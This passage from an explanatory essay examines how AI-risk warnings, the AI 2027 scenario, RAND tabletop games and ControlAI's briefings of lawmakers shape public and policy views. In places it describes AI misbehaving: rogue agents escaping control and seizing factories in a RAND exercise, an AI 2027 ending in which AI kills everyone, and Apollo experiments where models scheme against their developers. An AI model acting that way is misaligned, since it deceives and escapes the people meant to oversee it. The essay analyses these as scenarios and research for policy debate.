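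There seems to be no good measurement of how these letters affected public opinion. The Sentience Institute found in 2023 that about half of Americans worried that AI might cause human extinction, but anyone who had read a letter that year had probably also tried ChatGPT, so the survey can't separate the two effects. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's public panel raised its estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.07 points on a ten-point scale, while superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. If the panel heard the warnings issued in those months, its estimate changed very little in response.

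On 11 November 2026 the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman published *Yes, you should panic about AI*, an essay for general readers (Bregman, 2026). He admits that he used to side with the sceptics, then compares their record with that of people who expected rapid progress. He cites the engineer Dan Luu, who checked 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web by themselves and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. Bregman says that 2027 may be the wildest year in human history according to the camp he considers to have been right, and that the world is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

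Comparing track records is a sensible way for a newcomer to decide whom to trust, but Bregman compares an exceptionally good forecaster with an exceptionally bad one. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected AI to spread slowly through the economy, would have been a harder test. His claim about *AI 2027* also conflicts with Todd's estimate in October that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Bregman relies on evidence about how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, where the share of research tasks led by AI rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, while Todd's estimate covers the whole scenario. A reader who sees only the five-month figure will get a more frightening picture than one who also sees Todd's.

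### Alarmism and commercial interest

Critics of these warnings often question the motives behind them. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen has called people who warn about AI either naive or "self-interested opportunists", such as company heads who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. The charge of self-interest can't apply to everyone. Bregman points out that Kokotajlo had no job in the industry and nothing to sell when he made his 2021 predictions. Bregman does ask readers to subscribe, and alarming essays may well attract subscribers, but that is weak evidence that he is wrong.

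If executives meant their warnings as advertising to the public, the warnings have worked badly. Mamo argues that executives told people AI might take their jobs and never explained how it would help them, and that voters then rejected the industry's buildings almost everywhere they could. The warnings may still have impressed investors. Praise for AI is no less self-interested and doesn't persuade most people either. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a poll in which 32% of US voters agreed with Andreessen's statement that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and 31% disagreed.

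Warnings that people believe can also have side effects. In a British experiment with 1,202 people, those who imagined a future in which AI destroys more jobs than it creates reported a greater loss of trust in democratic institutions than those who imagined the opposite, according to ScienceBlog. Golin and Rauh found that workers who received bad news about their occupation became less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election. A government that wants support for retraining or unemployment insurance needs people to trust it and vote.

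The charge of alarmism is most serious when a warning names a date. Some of Menon and Zhang's participants read that AI able to replace teachers and nurses would arrive in 2026, and they now have a reason to discount the next such forecast. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is well informed. She expects his warning of upheaval within two years to come true half the time if he is well informed and a tenth of the time if he isn't. After one such warning fails, she should put the chance that he is well informed at 36%, and after a second failure at 24%. A forecaster who had said "a one-in-five chance by 2026" would have lost much less of her trust, but his forecast would have made a less striking headline.

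## Scenarios, exercises and demonstrations for policymakers

People who expect rapid AI progress often give policymakers much more than a one-sentence forecast with a date. They write them stories set in the near future, invite them to act out crises, and bring evidence to their offices. These methods give a fuller picture than the "whirling knives" Carlsmith once heard about, and some also have the policymaker play a role and make a decision.

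### How *AI 2027* builds a story from trends

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by five authors led by Kokotajlo, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month through the arrival of superhuman AI. It starts from existing trends, including those in computing power and time horizons, and extends them to estimate when AI would write software better than OpenBrain's best engineers, which the story places in March 2027.

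After that the old trends are a poor guide, because AI does much of the research that produces the next AI. AI 2027 therefore estimates how much faster research would go. In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its new AI, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because experiments still need time and computing power. Each better system then shortens the wait for the next. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills everyone by mid-2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and rebuilds its AI more safely.

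The team could not predict from trends how a president or a rival company would react, so it ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, but that the events remained the team's best guess.

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to a list of posts by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he founded. But the Trump administration has kept promoting rapid AI development, and nobody appears to have studied whether readers changed their plans.

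### The conjunction problem

Every detail makes a story less probable, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion was only one of the events that could lead to a suspension. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, so the story made more sense.

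An outside scorecard, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, lists 53 separate predictions from *AI 2027*. If each independently had an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all 53 coming true would be about 1 in 137,000. In fact, most of them depend on how fast AI improves, so they will tend to succeed or fail together, but a scenario this detailed is still almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it was one of many possible futures, the one that seemed most likely to the team, and that with unlimited time they would have described a range of them.

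A scenario can correctly predict an outcome but be wrong about how it happens. Suppose there are twenty mutually exclusive routes to superhuman AI by 2030, each with a 3% chance. Together they give the outcome a 60% chance. Someone who can't picture any of these routes may put that chance far too low, and a detailed scenario can correct that. It can also make her estimate too high if she judges the outcome's probability by how convincing the scenario feels.

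### How the authors moved their dates

When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, meaning he thought the event was as likely as not to have happened by then. The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they considered most likely. A forecast's mode can be earlier than its median, since someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2029.

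The table gives the median dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
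| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers noticed the last of these changes. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* over a story that the authors now expected AI to code by itself in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. The AI Futures Project objected that such reports exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new figure based on medians. Some reports had also mistaken Lifland's settings on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view. The team changed the website and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. The complaint is fair, but a title with a year in it makes the mistake easy, and people who read only headlines won't see the foreword.

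But in April 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team protects its credibility when a date slips mainly by updating its forecasts regularly in both directions.

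Scenarios, exercises and demonstrations don't settle how to judge a warning that people may have acted on. *Consider chilling out in 2028* points out that if the predicted disaster doesn't happen, believers can say the scenario went viral and helped to prevent it. The essay asks believers to decide beforehand what evidence would distinguish a successful warning from a mistaken one.

### How events compare with the story

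AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%, the same range that Todd gave in October. At 75%, counting from April 2025, the world in August 2026 had reached the point that the scenario placed in April 2026. If that pace continued, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

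The authors consider their account of early 2026 ("Coding Automation") very accurate. They did worse on the middle of the year, when the story has China merging its AI projects and making the purchase of computing power a top priority. They also doubt that real AI companies are as secure against theft as the fictional OpenBrain is by then.

Their biggest numerical error was about public opinion. They expected AI to become much more prominent in a survey of what people care about, but the survey showed no increase. They suspect they chose a poor measure, since AI does seem to get more attention than it did a year earlier. People who already feel a forecast may also overestimate how soon others will feel it.

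The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on which measures they include. The *AI 2027 Tracker* counts 27 of the 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 as behind, with the rest still emerging or too early to test. Only 14 of the 27 are confirmed, and whether a prediction is "on track" depends heavily on the scorer's judgement.

### A RAND exercise from briefing to debrief

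Role-play exercises make participants take the decisions that they would only read about in a written scenario. The research organisation RAND runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of one such exercise, in which an AI escapes human control.

Ten to sixteen people take part in the exercise without any preparation. Each plays a member of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. An expert briefs them on a cyberattack that has hijacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. The players ask questions, debate the options and recommend a response.

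The game then jumps forward a week. The expert reports that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack and are now spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories. The players decide again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reassess their first decisions and, in some exercises, to work backwards to what the government could have done before the crisis.

Note-takers found that almost everything in the players' response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. Players who suspected China wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also found they didn't know which infrastructure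 to unplug first, or whether the government could shut down particular systems at all.

A game might turn a stated belief into plans. An official may sincerely agree that AI could cause a national emergency but never have asked herself whom she would phone. After two hours of play, she knows there is no list of what to unplug and can ask someone to write one.

The results partly reflect the design, since an attack by an unknown enemy naturally makes players talk about finding the culprit. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND paid for the work with its own income and money from donors, including Open Philanthropy, and says its donors have no influence over its findings.

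The games also place the crisis in the near future. RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months ahead. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to develop advanced AI. It explains that the designers assumed fairly fast progress partly because nobody can realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100. The paper adds that such progress was far from certain. A player may leave feeling that AGI is close even though the game offered no evidence that it is.

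Players may also leave an exercise with the opinions they brought to it. In another RAND exercise, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

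### What happens after an exercise

Girven, a member of RAND's team, says it had run 52 sessions within about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds. No published study appears to have followed the players to see what they later believed or decided. Tabletop exercises are harder to evaluate than fire drills, where an observer can time how long people take to leave the building, because players only talk about what they would do. According to Domestic Preparedness, a trade journal, the field has no standard way to measure whether such exercises work.

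Even the organisers of an exercise may not know why the players acted as they did. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* (2026) took officials through four imaginary weeks of AI-assisted cyberattacks and disinformation. The officials mostly stayed within their own agencies and reacted to each attack as it came. The organisers thought this might mean the agencies had no working relationships or agreed procedures. But the players may have been keeping to their roles in the game, although facilitators had told them they could work together.

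An exercise can also expose a real weakness but lead to little change. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise's report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The ministers who wrongly believed in February 2020 that Britain was ready could have learned from the report that it was not. By June 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had fully addressed only 8 of the exercise's 22 detailed lessons, according to the National Audit Office.

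### What lawmakers see in a briefing

A lawmaker with no time for an exercise may still accept a 45-minute meeting. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Its policy adviser, García Martínez, describes these meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

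She starts with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and hands over the list of signatories, so that lawmakers hear the claim from Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies rather than from a stranger. She also brings opinion polls and newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep. For evidence about AI itself, she recommends a video under two minutes long in which Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, presents experiments on AI models that schemed against their developers. She then asks the lawmakers to sign the group's campaign statement.

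One obstacle on her list is "Not feeling the AGI". She estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot occasionally. One aide told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Lawmakers who had asked it to write a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, but she thinks this is still far from feeling the AGI. She jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch.

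Other lawmakers could imagine the danger but thought nobody could manage it. They said Parliament hadn't even got videos of suicides off the internet, so they doubted it could do anything about something as powerful as AI. García Martínez replies that this is the reason to act before the technology exists. Another parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project. A demonstration of what AI can do would not have changed that belief, because the belief was about company boards.

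In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI regulation with a live demonstration, playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken in an AI copy of his voice. That September he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a framework for AI legislation. The demonstration can't be what convinced him to take up the issue, because he was already chairing a hearing on it.

### From signatures to laws

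A third of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support the campaign. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that by May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters from more than 160 meetings, and that about 48.5% of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Its two authors declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

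As García Martínez herself points out, signing in public is better evidence than telling a visitor that the meeting was interesting. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the emails, and nobody asked for their views beforehand. Signers also commit to less than it may seem, because on extinction the statement says only that scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority, which a lawmaker could sign without sharing that view. The statement does claim directly that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems.

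Two debates in the House of Lords followed the campaign, and some supporters have gone further and sought legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency, a power similar to one RAND's players had wanted. Sobel has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence, though Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

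Support in Parliament is a poor guide to what becomes law. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, and the Climate Change Act passed within three and a half years of the campaign's launch. Zero Hour has won the support of 246 parliamentarians for another environmental bill since 2020, but the bill still isn't law. Friends of the Earth also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations.

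It is also hard to tell what effect any one briefing had. In July 2026 researchers from the University of Oxford told MPs that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced AI systems, and a parliamentary committee published a similar warning the next day (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)). The committee must have reached that view earlier, because a report takes more than a day to write. Lawmakers who hear from a campaign group also hear from other people. For example, a House of Lords Library briefing on the control of advanced AI quotes a question to the government that cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. By lgonza's count, ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

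### Before-and-after surveys and controlled experiments

Surveys taken before and after an event measure changes in stated belief more directly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI before and after an event at Harvard, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The audience was already very worried, there was no comparison group, and people answered on the day of the event. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that short readings did not significantly change the beliefs of people with training or work experience in machine learning.

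Controlled experiments in other fields suggest that imagining a future can change what people do. In a study published in 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter visited households in Tempe, Arizona, before cable television became available there. They described its benefits to some people and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying the same benefits. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 20% of the first group and 47% of the second signed up.

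That is a bigger effect on behaviour than anyone has shown for an AI scenario, but subscribing to cable is cheap and easy, unlike rewriting a country's unemployment insurance. Both groups had heard about the same benefits, so the result also shows how much influence the person who chooses the picture has.

Scenarios also affect professional judgement. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked transport experts to judge long-term infrastructure investments before and after working through scenarios. The experts favoured an investment more after considering a scenario in which it would be useful. After several scenarios, they leaned towards investments that would leave their options open. A minister who reads only *AI 2027* may therefore prepare for that particular future. Working through several scenarios may instead lead the minister to choose preparations that suit more than one future.

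### Selecting what policymakers picture

Designers have some ways to limit this influence. RAND uses nine different crises, and *AI 2027* has two endings and publishes the research behind its estimates. At the Malaysian exercise, Rear Admiral Fadhil Abdul Rahman called for unpredictable events and a team playing the enemy, so that players wouldn't rehearse a comfortable script. But all of these scenarios and exercises begin with something going wrong. An exercise in which AI progress stalls, and officials have to justify what they spent preparing for it, would test a different kind of judgement.

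Short demonstrations leave less time for a balanced account. In the experiments that ControlAI uses, Apollo gave models a goal and put them in situations where deceiving their developers would help them achieve it. A two-minute video of the most interesting results can show that models are able to scheme, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Chatham House (2025), a research institute that doesn't campaign against superintelligence, had more time in a three-day workshop on AI and security that it helped to run for 30 parliamentarians from 15 legislatures.

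### Alarm and a usable response

A vivid forecast can also leave people worse prepared if it offers them nothing to do. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader told the *AI 2027* team that most people they knew who had taken the scenario seriously had reacted with "hopeless, inert despair", which is roughly what protection motivation theory would predict.

The team answered that it was planning a "playbook" of recommendations for governments and companies. It published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, fifteen months after the scenario, and tentative proposals for American regulation in August. RAND asks its players which plans and capabilities they lacked, and ControlAI ends its briefings with a request that lawmakers can meet at once, such as signing a statement. One risk is that lawmakers who sign may feel they have done their part.

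One of the clearest cases of a story leading to policy comes from computer security. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could really happen, and a week later the chairman told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film only raised the question; Reagan could order officials to answer it, and some had been working on the problem for years.
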